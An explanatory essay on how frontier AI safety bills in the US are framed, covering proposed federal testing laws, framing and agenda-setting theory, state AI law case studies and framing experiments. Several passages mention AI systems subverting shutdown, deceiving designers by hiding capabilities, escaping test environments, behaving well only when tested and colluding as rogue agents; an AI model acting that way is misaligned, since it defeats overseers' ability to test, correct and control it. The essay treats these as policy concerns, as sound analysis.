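# Presenting AI safety rules in terms that legislatures already accept

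## What a policy frame is and why AI safety rules are disputed

Policy framing means describing an issue so that one problem, one cause and one remedy stand out. It matters in legislation because a single rule usually has several honest descriptions, and lawmakers may respond to the description as much as to the rule. For example, some supporters of rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) fear above all a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. They can argue for a rule on that ground, or they can present the rule as a kind that legislatures already pass, such as a product test, a security measure or a protection for children.

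One proposed AI safety rule would require outsiders to test a powerful model before the public can use it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put a version of this rule into the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that fix how the model behaves) on request. Developers who didn't join could not release the model, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

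The bill's definitions present the rule as a guard against loss of control. Testers would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system subverting its shutdown mechanism, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, perhaps by hiding what it can do. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI might pose existential threats to humanity. The bill equally fits the more familiar description in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), an announcement from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. There the rule resembles an ordinary product inspection, in which developers would "submit product information" before deploying new technology. FedScoop reported that Hawley promised "common-sense testing and oversight".

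The split can appear within a single press release. In November 2026, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create federal safety requirements for frontier models. In the release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that the companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other firms. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, asked that companies "show they've done their homework" and that "an outside set of eyes" check it.

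### What a frame contains

Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives a much-used definition from communication research. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A person who frames an issue can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

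Advocates of the testing rule can perform all four functions with either description of it. For someone who argues from loss of control, the problem is a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, and the cause is technology that advances faster than its developers' ability to control it. The judgement is that nobody has the right to take that gamble. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" in support of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The remedy, short of a ban, is a test whose results somebody has the power to act on.

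People who argue from product testing see the problem as a faulty product reaching the public, and the cause as a maker judging the safety of its own product. They believe AI companies have no claim to an exemption that other industries lack, and they propose an independent test as the remedy. Hatheway (2026) makes this argument in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, comparing AI companies to drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration sets.

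Supporters of the two frames agree on the test but disagree about what should happen when a system fails it. If AI is treated as a product, the developer fixes the fault. On the loss-of-control view, if the system failed because it deceived its testers, it may be one that nobody should keep building. Sanders and Casar reach that conclusion before any test.

Entman made two further points that apply to bills. First, a text need not include all four functions. Maloy's remark about homework contains a remedy and hints at a cause, but leaves out what might go wrong. Second, what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. The ordinary product-testing frame omits the possibility that a model behaves well because it is being tested, so a drafter who thinks only of products may never ask for a test that would detect this. The loss-of-control frame also draws attention away from the risk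 that a criminal will use a model that follows instructions perfectly.

### Accepted frames and two sorts of purpose

Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture, and he described the culture as a stock of commonly invoked frames. A legislature has its own stock. An **accepted frame** is one under which a legislature already passes laws and has committees, agencies and legal powers to match. Product safety and national security are both accepted frames. Loss of control is a newer one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, reports that it entered American frontier bills with California's SB 53 of 2025, followed by New York and Illinois. In Congress, it has appeared only in proposals. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested in October 2026 that the National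 Institute of Standards and Technology write standards to guard against loss of control, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

A **restrictive rule** forbids, delays or sets conditions on building or using something. Hawley and Blumenthal's test is a restrictive rule because no developer could release a covered model without taking part. The term doesn't cover a company's promise to hire an auditor.

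The **underlying purpose** of a rule is the harm that its advocates mainly want to prevent. Its **stated purpose** is the harm that the bill's text and its sponsors say it prevents. The two can differ without anyone lying. The opening declaration of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets. A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works to prevent human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill for a narrower reason, calling it "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Somebody else might back it to protect jobs. Because each backer can have a different underlying purpose, any claim about the bill's "real" purpose leaves open whose purpose is meant.

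### Emphasis, alteration and concealment

People who complain about framing often treat three different acts as one. The mildest is **emphasis**, in which an advocate picks one true reason among several without changing the rule. Hawley's announcement stressed national security, civil liberties and labour protections, all of which appear in the bill. A developer has the same duty to join the tests whichever reason persuades a listener.

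**Alteration** means changing the rule to fit the reason given for it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, designs pre-release testing as a security measure. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model for 30 days, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. Reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not for loss of control. The test would therefore satisfy a backer who mainly fears cyberattack, but only partly serve one who supported testing because they feared loss of control. It would still have some value to the second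 backer because a model that can break into other people's systems is presumably also better able to escape its own.

Not every change to a bill results from a frame. In July 2025, California legislators added to SB 53 a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text. New York legislators dropped the same duty from the RAISE Act, while Illinois legislators kept it in SB 315. CSIS links the removals to industry opposition, which is ordinary bargaining. Showing that a frame changed a rule requires evidence that the stated reason, and not merely a strong lobby, explains what was added or removed.

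Framing has a bad name because of **concealment**, in which an advocate hides his real reason and offers another in its place. Establishing concealment takes evidence of what a bill's sponsors believed, beyond the text of the bill. The frontier AI bills of 2026 do not obviously involve it, since several of their sponsors talk openly about loss of control. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". Whether concealment is ever defensible is a separate, ethical question.

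### Where in the process a frame can matter

A bill's frame can matter at each stage before it takes effect, starting with drafting, when the drafters decide which dangers the definitions cover. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for containment language in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

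Bills next go to committees according to their subject. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The two representatives split it up, and the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce, the committee that writes consumer protection law. A bill that clears committee then needs a floor vote, where most members had no part in drafting it and want a reason for their vote that they can repeat to their voters.

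A president or governor then signs the bill or refuses. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection was to the bill's scope, so describing the same bill differently would not have answered it. President Trump said in September 2026 that existing authorities were adequate. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, described this as an indication that he would not sign any new AI rules.

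Enforcing AI safety rules may require different experts for different dangers. A Democratic aide on the Commerce Committee told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security experts, while outside testers might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators and escape from test environments. If so, a frame that determines which agency runs the tests also partly determines which dangers the testers will find.

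Courts are the last to consider a rule, though some drafters give them a role from the start. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws, and a judge hearing such a challenge may have reason to consider the law's purpose.

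### Who disputes frontier AI rules, and why

People disagree about AI safety rules for several reasons, which do not divide neatly by party. Some opponents doubt the danger, or at least the need to act on it. Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology down as "negative forces", CNA reported. Others worry about the cost to innovation, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". Competition with China adds to that worry. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, warned in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that a patchwork of fifty state laws would leave America behind. Supporters of binding rules distrust the companies. Schiff sees "too much profit motive" for voluntary safeguards to hold, according to MeriTalk's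 *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. But distrust can also count against a rule. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that mandatory testing would favour large, well-funded firms. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that even voluntary review could be used against companies that quarrel with the administration, according to his comment in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Washington and the states also have a long-running dispute over who makes the rules. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models for three years, while Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

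Few people openly oppose outside testing. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that includes third-party evaluations, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The harder dispute is over who can require a test, who runs it, and whether a bad result can stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress in early December on these points. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release and rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.

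Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so one of these bills may well reach the floor in 2027. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

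## How a frame changes a bill's route through a legislature

The subject of each of these bills decides which committee takes it, and people can disagree about the subject when the technology is new. A drafter who treats a dangerous model as a faulty product sends the bill towards the members who write consumer law. If she treats it as a weapon, the armed services and intelligence committees can claim it. Her choice also helps determine which agency is given the work. Hawley and Blumenthal put their testing programme in the Department of Energy, while Gottheimer and Lawler, who wrote a security bill, gave theirs to the National Security Agency.

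The committee then invites witnesses, whose evidence affects which legal tools look reasonable. The interest groups that usually deal with the committee also take notice. Meanwhile, members of each party begin to recognise the bill as the sort their side supports or opposes.

### Policy image and venue

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the standard account of the first step in 1993. Their theory rests on two ideas, which Cairney explains in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011). A **policy image** is how people understand and discuss a policy. A **venue** is an institution with the authority to decide on it, such as a government department, a congressional committee or a court.

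An issue's image and the venue that handles it reinforce each other. As long as everyone sees an issue as a farming matter, the agriculture committee has the obvious claim to it, and groups close to that committee have good reason to preserve that image. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly. Groups outside the monopoly can present a different image of the issue to a venue that may be more receptive, a tactic known as venue shopping. Once a second venue takes up the issue, the new image gains respectability, more people get involved, and other venues have a reason to act.

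In the early twentieth century, Americans saw tobacco mainly as a valuable crop, and Congress left it largely to the agriculture committees. Anti-smoking groups began to change that image in the 1950s, and the surgeon general's 1964 report established tobacco's new image as a cause of disease. From the mid-1970s, health committees held more hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees did. Both descriptions were accurate, but they led to different laws. Cairney notes that a government that looks at smoking as a health problem restricts it, while one that looks at the economics supports the industry.

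Tobacco also shows that the process can be slow and that advocates rarely succeed with words alone, since tobacco's opponents also had medical evidence. Pesticides similarly left the agriculture committees' control, but only after two large insect-eradication campaigns failed in 1957 and the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a contaminated crop in 1959.

In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) provide more systematic evidence by following a series of issues through committee hearings. They found that particular committees tended to favor one side of an issue, and that new committees often claimed an issue once people had redefined it. A committee chair can do this without a bill. According to Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, strict rules govern which committee may consider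 legislation, but chairs have more freedom over hearings that are not about a bill. They theorize that ambitious chairs use those hearings to claim new issues and to force a rival committee to act. A frame therefore gives a chair who already wants an issue an argument for having it, but does not automatically send a bill to that chair's committee.

The theory grew out of American politics, where power is unusually scattered, and it may fit other countries less well. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on fifty years of British nuclear policy, found some support for the theory but also weaknesses in it.

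### From the committee room to party loyalties

*How Are Politicians Informed*, a study of witnesses in Congress, found that the mix of witnesses varies by committee and over time, and that partisan considerations can affect how much a committee relies on outsiders and which ones it asks. Dye, in a draft paper on congressional hearings, predicts that academics make up a larger share of the experts when an issue is new, and a smaller share once other people have produced expertise that lawmakers can use. If that is right, academics will make up a larger share of the experts at hearings on early AI bills than on later ones, however the bills are framed.

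In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) extended the analysis to political parties. They studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI had no committee or established coalition of its own, and identified four things that can trigger party loyalties: the definition of the problem, the legal tool, the people who take part, and the policy subsystem. A **policy subsystem** is the set of lawmakers, agencies, interest groups and habits of thought that form around one policy area, such as insurance or education.

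Their main idea is **subsystem shopping**, which means attaching a new issue to whichever subsystem offers the easiest politics. Unlike venue shopping, it changes what a decision is about, but not necessarily who makes it. For example, an advocate who loses in the legislature and goes to court is venue shopping, while one who stays with the same committee and persuades its members to treat a bail bill as a bill about government computers is subsystem shopping. Changing a bill's subject often changes which committee hears it, so an advocate may do both at once.

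### What state legislators told the researchers

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators to follow up an earlier field experiment on how legislators respond to material about AI. Only 129 offices, about 2%, replied, from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. No one from California, which later passed SB 53, took part.

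Respondents broadly agreed that something should be done about AI, but the parties divided over who should act and how. Of those who answered, 96% supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products had 45% support, again without a significant party difference.

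| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Government should oversee AI but not formally regulate it | 33% | 53% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
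| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Another 8% of Republicans wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI capacity and expertise. This gap matters for any rule that relies on government testers.

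The parties also trusted different sources on AI policy. When ranking seven kinds of source, Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics in general. But on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties ranked academics second on average, and on security and competitiveness both ranked them third.

The survey's sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties of less than about 18 points could plausibly be due to chance. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are well above that. The gap on privacy is only 9 points, so the parties may agree on privacy or disagree modestly. The legislators who answered an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

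The survey's wording may have widened some gaps. Before the question about police use, respondents were told that civil rights groups and some researchers think predictive policing increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods without reducing crime. A Republican who then judged the benefits greater may have been reacting to the civil rights groups as much as to the software. That reaction would be an example of a party cue, but the possibility makes the 33-point gap a poor measure of the parties' views of the technology.

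### Four state cases

From 2019 to 2022, states enacted 19 laws specifically about AI. Most promoted AI, set up a study of it or added to the state's own capacity, and only six regulated it. Jacobson and colleagues examined five of the six, grouped into four cases, using votes, testimony and debates.

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered HB 118, a bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The original bill would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. Supporters told the House judiciary committee that the software could bring racial bias into the courts, but one representative denied that such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence attorneys, also objected. He said that the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money, and that the bill would delay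 a real reform because of "a theoretical potential problem".

The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, turned to transparency, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to any one factor. The bill passed the committee narrowly. Legislators then removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, but kept the requirement to make the documents behind them public, with no exception for trade secrets. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

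The bill also moved into a different policy subsystem, although the same House committee was still handling it. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested members who had opposed the bill. They could now think of the bill as a check on how the state uses technology, a subject on which Idaho's parties had no settled disagreement.

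Other factors also worked against the bill's bias test, so the new frame may not explain its removal. Some legislators doubted that anyone could certify a tool as free of bias, an objection they would have raised however the bill was described. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, also played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. His members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a reason to want almost any law that cast suspicion on the software. Clayton told the committee that transparency was the most important part, whether or not anybody could solve the problem of racial bias.

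**Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** The first Illinois law, HB 2557, required employers that used AI to review interview videos to notify job applicants and get their consent. The House labour committee approved it without debate, and two of the three people who registered support at one House hearing represented the Chamber of Commerce. On the floor, Representative Williams, a Democrat, stressed that a notice was uncontroversial. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, agreed that it was a good "personal protection bill".

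Two years later, HB 53 added a requirement that employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state department if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The bill had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican who supported it, called it "dipping our toe in the water". A small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it, and some critics complained that it would burden small businesses.

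HB 53 went before a House committee on cyber security and data analytics, which sounds like a calmer setting for it than a labour committee, but race still came up in the debate. The sponsors had changed both the problem, from privacy to bias, and the tool, from a notice to a report, in the same bill. The Republicans who objected may have disliked either change, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the new frame.

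Colorado's SB 169 (2021) required insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination and report on them. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Legislators argued about whether racial bias in insurance was a serious problem and whether the market or the government should deal with it. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

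**Colorado facial recognition, 2022.** A year later Colorado passed S 113, which paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools and set interim rules for their use. Republicans split, and some who had argued loudly against the insurance bill voted for this one. Six academics testified, all in favour. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little experience of lobbying. The technology's users disagreed. The police chiefs' representative wanted a pause until the state had rules, while the head of an information-sharing consortium argued that the tools could improve public safety if agencies used them under reasonable policies.

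Jacobson and colleagues credit the result partly to subsystem shopping. A bill only about police would have divided legislators along the usual party lines on crime, and adding schools weakened that division. The researchers also credit the academics and the lack of a united lobby.

The votes may have a simpler explanation than framing. The insurance bill restricted private companies, while the facial recognition bill restricted the government. A conservative who distrusts both regulation and state surveillance could have voted against the first and for the second however they were framed. If that distinction explains the votes, the insurance bill is the better guide to frontier AI bills, since most of those would restrict private developers.

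The two Colorado bills also complicate the idea that lawmakers of both parties agree only on light legal instruments such as notice, consent or disclosure. The pause on purchases was stricter than having a company test its own prices, and it attracted more Republicans.

### Pseudo-consensus

Still, the two laws with the least opposition, in Idaho and in Illinois in 2019, were weak. Jacobson and colleagues warn that votes like these can reflect a **pseudo-consensus**, in which both parties support the same light rule but expect it to lead to different things. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it costs little, tacitly approves the technology and heads off a stronger rule, while Democrats may accept it because nothing stronger would pass and they hope to add to it later. Both parties are satisfied until someone proposes a stronger rule.

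In the Illinois debates, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, objected that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers an excuse to use the software. In 2021, some Republicans who had voted for the notice law did not support a duty to report. This evidence fits a pseudo-consensus but does not prove one, because the researchers inferred most of the motives from the debates rather than asking the members. Some Republicans may simply have liked consent and disliked racial statistics.

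Advocates of AI restrictions risk assuming that legislators who support a disclosure law would also support a power to stop a release. A frame that makes the first law easy to pass may do so by hiding disagreement about the second. Sponsors can test for this by asking supporters early whether they would accept the stronger rule, though they may lose some of them by asking.

The researchers studied only bills that became law, because these have fuller records of votes and testimony. They acknowledge that they therefore could not observe cases in which a partisan trigger killed a bill. Suppose ten sponsors had dropped talk of bias in favour of transparency and nine of their bills had died anyway. A study of enacted laws would include only the one that passed. Idaho therefore shows that a change of frame can accompany a unanimous vote, but not how often it produces one.

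The period also matters, because the study ends in 2022, before chatbots led voters to argue about AI. None of the five laws dealt with frontier models or loss of control, and the companies that sold the software were often absent or badly organised. Jacobson and colleagues note that developers have since become more coordinated in their lobbying, and they expect compromise to become harder as the parties link AI to issues they are already known for.

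### Why frames wear out

A new frame works best on people who have not made up their minds. The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians are no longer undecided about AI safety. In 2023, he writes, they knew they did not understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Those experts could add a warning to the explanation and choose a frame to suit the listener, such as national security for a conservative or the power of big technology companies for a liberal.

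He thinks both advantages have since disappeared. Politicians now believe they understand AI, whether or not they do, so they treat a briefing as lobbying. Many Republicans also associate AI safety with the Biden administration and will ask whether a proposal is what the other side wanted last year. Advocates now have records too, and an aide can find out in one search where an expert stood on SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024. The term "AI safety" has also lost favor. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the federal AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

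Leicht concludes that a new name for an old programme will fail. He imagines a "head of AI security" who asks Congress for the same limits on openly released models that he asked for as head of AI safety. Somebody will ask what has changed, and he can't reply that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht thinks a new name can help, but only after advocates change their agenda, which means giving up some of what they wanted. In the terms used earlier, he thinks emphasis no longer works and only alteration will. Alteration may leave a rule that covers less than its first supporters hoped.

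In an earlier essay, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) observed that many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its sponsors made real concessions. He expected them to be more effective against the next bill because they already knew one another and knew which attacks to use. He suggested that advocates might have done better to build government institutions first and leave binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. It is hard to know how much weight to give this suggestion, because a bill that imposes duties on large companies will meet organised opposition whenever it appears, and waiting might only have postponed the fight.

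Leicht offers a political judgement based on experience and examples, with no count of changed votes, and later events only partly support it. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, yet by December of that year Democrats were leading sponsors of all three of the main frontier AI bills in Congress. Some Republicans have been open to persuasion too. Maloy co-sponsors one of those three bills, and Hawley put his name to a bill that provides for loss-of-control testing, so he evidently did not need the agenda to be narrowed or disguised. Lawler's security bill fits Leicht's theory better, since it leaves out loss of control.

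However, a handful of Republican sponsors is far from a majority of the party, and President Trump has said that existing authorities are adequate. Leicht also allowed that accidents could change the politics, and Subramanyam asked for containment language in the FRONTIER Act after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. If incidents like that one explain why members of Congress have changed their positions, their views were less fixed than Leicht feared, but a better frame did not cause the change.

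## What experiments show about framing

Leicht bases his claim that new names no longer persuade politicians on his experience, and the state laws show only that a change of frame came before some votes. Experiments can provide firmer evidence. If researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference in their responses probably comes from the message.

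The conclusions we can draw from a framing experiment depend on which response the researchers measure. **Engagement** is paying attention, for example by opening a document or attending a briefing. **Opinion** is what people say they support. A **roll-call vote** is a legislator's recorded vote on a bill. One doesn't always lead to another, since a legislator may study a bill closely in order to defeat it, or vote against one she likes because her party's leaders oppose it.

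### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the choice AI advocates face. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages. Some contained a narrative, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the frame, emphasising either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

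The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. According to their summary, Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, narratives raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, and they concluded that stories worked just as well as expertise. The two frames also did equally well in both parties.

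Both percentages are relative increases, so their practical size depends on the share of offices in the control group that engaged. A 34% rise means about one more office in every hundred if that share was 3%, and about ten more if it was 30%.

Schiff and Schiff found that the two frames drew similar engagement, so a large advantage for either is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. If one office in twenty engaged, for example, an experiment of this size could miss a gap of about one percentage point between the frames, which would be a fifth of all the engagement it recorded.

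Clicks are also weak evidence of what legislators want. The emails offered information and a webinar but did not ask anyone to support a restriction. A legislator who opened the material on competition with China might have wanted fewer rules for AI companies, and in some offices an aide probably clicked instead.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, as were offices in better-resourced legislatures. Several states have passed AI laws since 2021, so the same emails might interest fewer people today. That would fit Leicht's view that politicians used to be more open to experts.

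A Danish experiment suggests that the kind of evidence in an email can also matter. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg invited more than 6,000 political candidates to view a tailored report, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. They randomly varied whether the report covered public concern, the attention of rival parties, news stories or statistics about a problem. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest. Advocates who warn of a loss of control over AI may be at a disadvantage, since they have fewer past cases to count than those who warn of fraud or car accidents.

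Frames may also differ more in their effect on what politicians say publicly than on what they click on. Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from members of the public with messages from the two Congresses that sat between 2017 and early 2021. He modeled the timing statistically to test whether the public took up a frame before Congress did. The public led Congress's attention to AI only when people discussed its economic side, not when they discussed its ethics.

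This was not an experiment, and a news story could have reached the public first and Congress a little later without either influencing the other. But the contrast with the emails is plausible, because a legislator can click on a link about ethics without consequence, while voters learn what she cares about from her public messages. A frame could therefore get an advocate a hearing without being one the legislator wants to repeat.

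### Frames and public opinion

Most framing experiments test ordinary citizens. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Social scientists usually call an effect medium when it is about half a standard deviation, which would put the average person who saw the frame above roughly 69% of those who did not.

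Framing effects were small in more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames. By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move the average person above only 58% of the comparison group.

Supporters and opponents of a bill usually describe it differently. A sponsor may call a pre-release test an ordinary product inspection, while an opponent calls it red tape that will help China. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond when they hear more than one side of an issue, using urban growth management and an extremist group's right to rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the influence of frames but did not remove it. An experiment that presents only the sponsor's description therefore shows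 roughly the best result the sponsor could expect.

Climate policy is a closer parallel to AI safety, because its advocates have also looked for a more appealing reason to support the same restriction. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two survey experiments with nearly 1,700 Americans. Each participant read a text that justified cutting greenhouse gases by one benefit: lower climate risk, a stronger economy, a closer community or better health. The experiments then measured support for government policy, willingness to change personal behaviour, and a broader readiness to act as an environmental citizen.

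The alternative justifications did no better than climate risk on any of the three measures, and their average effects were very weak and not statistically significant. The new frames also failed to win over people who doubted climate change, the group they might have been expected to help most. Some of the larger estimates for doubters were negative, though these too could have been due to chance. An earlier experiment had found that such frames worked, and Bernauer and McGrath had copied parts of its wording.

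The researchers suggest that people had already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more short text made little difference. Ideology, income and social norms also shape views on climate policy, and a new justification doesn't change them. With a few hundred readers for each text, the researchers could probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a small one.

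A frame can change people's mood without changing their support for a policy. Climate Home News contrasted the result with a 2012 study in which a focus on public health made people feel hopeful about climate change. Hope is compatible with support for a policy, but it is not a measure of that support.

Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as their main argument, because money and public attention are limited and the benefit of switching is unclear. The new frames did not raise public support, but they did not clearly lower it either, so an advocate who wants a different frame for another reason, such as getting a bill to a friendlier committee, might lose little with the public by adopting it.

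Some people who did not think climate change was serious still supported government action on it. Similarly, some voters may think that somebody should test AI models even if they don't believe a model could escape its makers' control.

Framing may influence opinion more on AI than on climate change, since fewer people have settled views about AI. That difference would shrink as the parties take sides. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, in which frames and party cues reinforced voters' existing party loyalties regardless of the message's direction. The effect was strongest among voters who knew little about politics and supported the party that "owned" the issue, so advocates cannot assume that the least informed voters are the easiest to persuade.

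### Testing AI rules and messages

The largest recent experiment on AI rules varied what the rules would do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary regulations and chose the one they preferred. Each regulation aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. The features varied randomly and independently in this conjoint experiment, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

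A regulation's objective mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Respondents judged separate sets of proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and preferred safety in all three. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weaker in India. In China, respondents also leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant.

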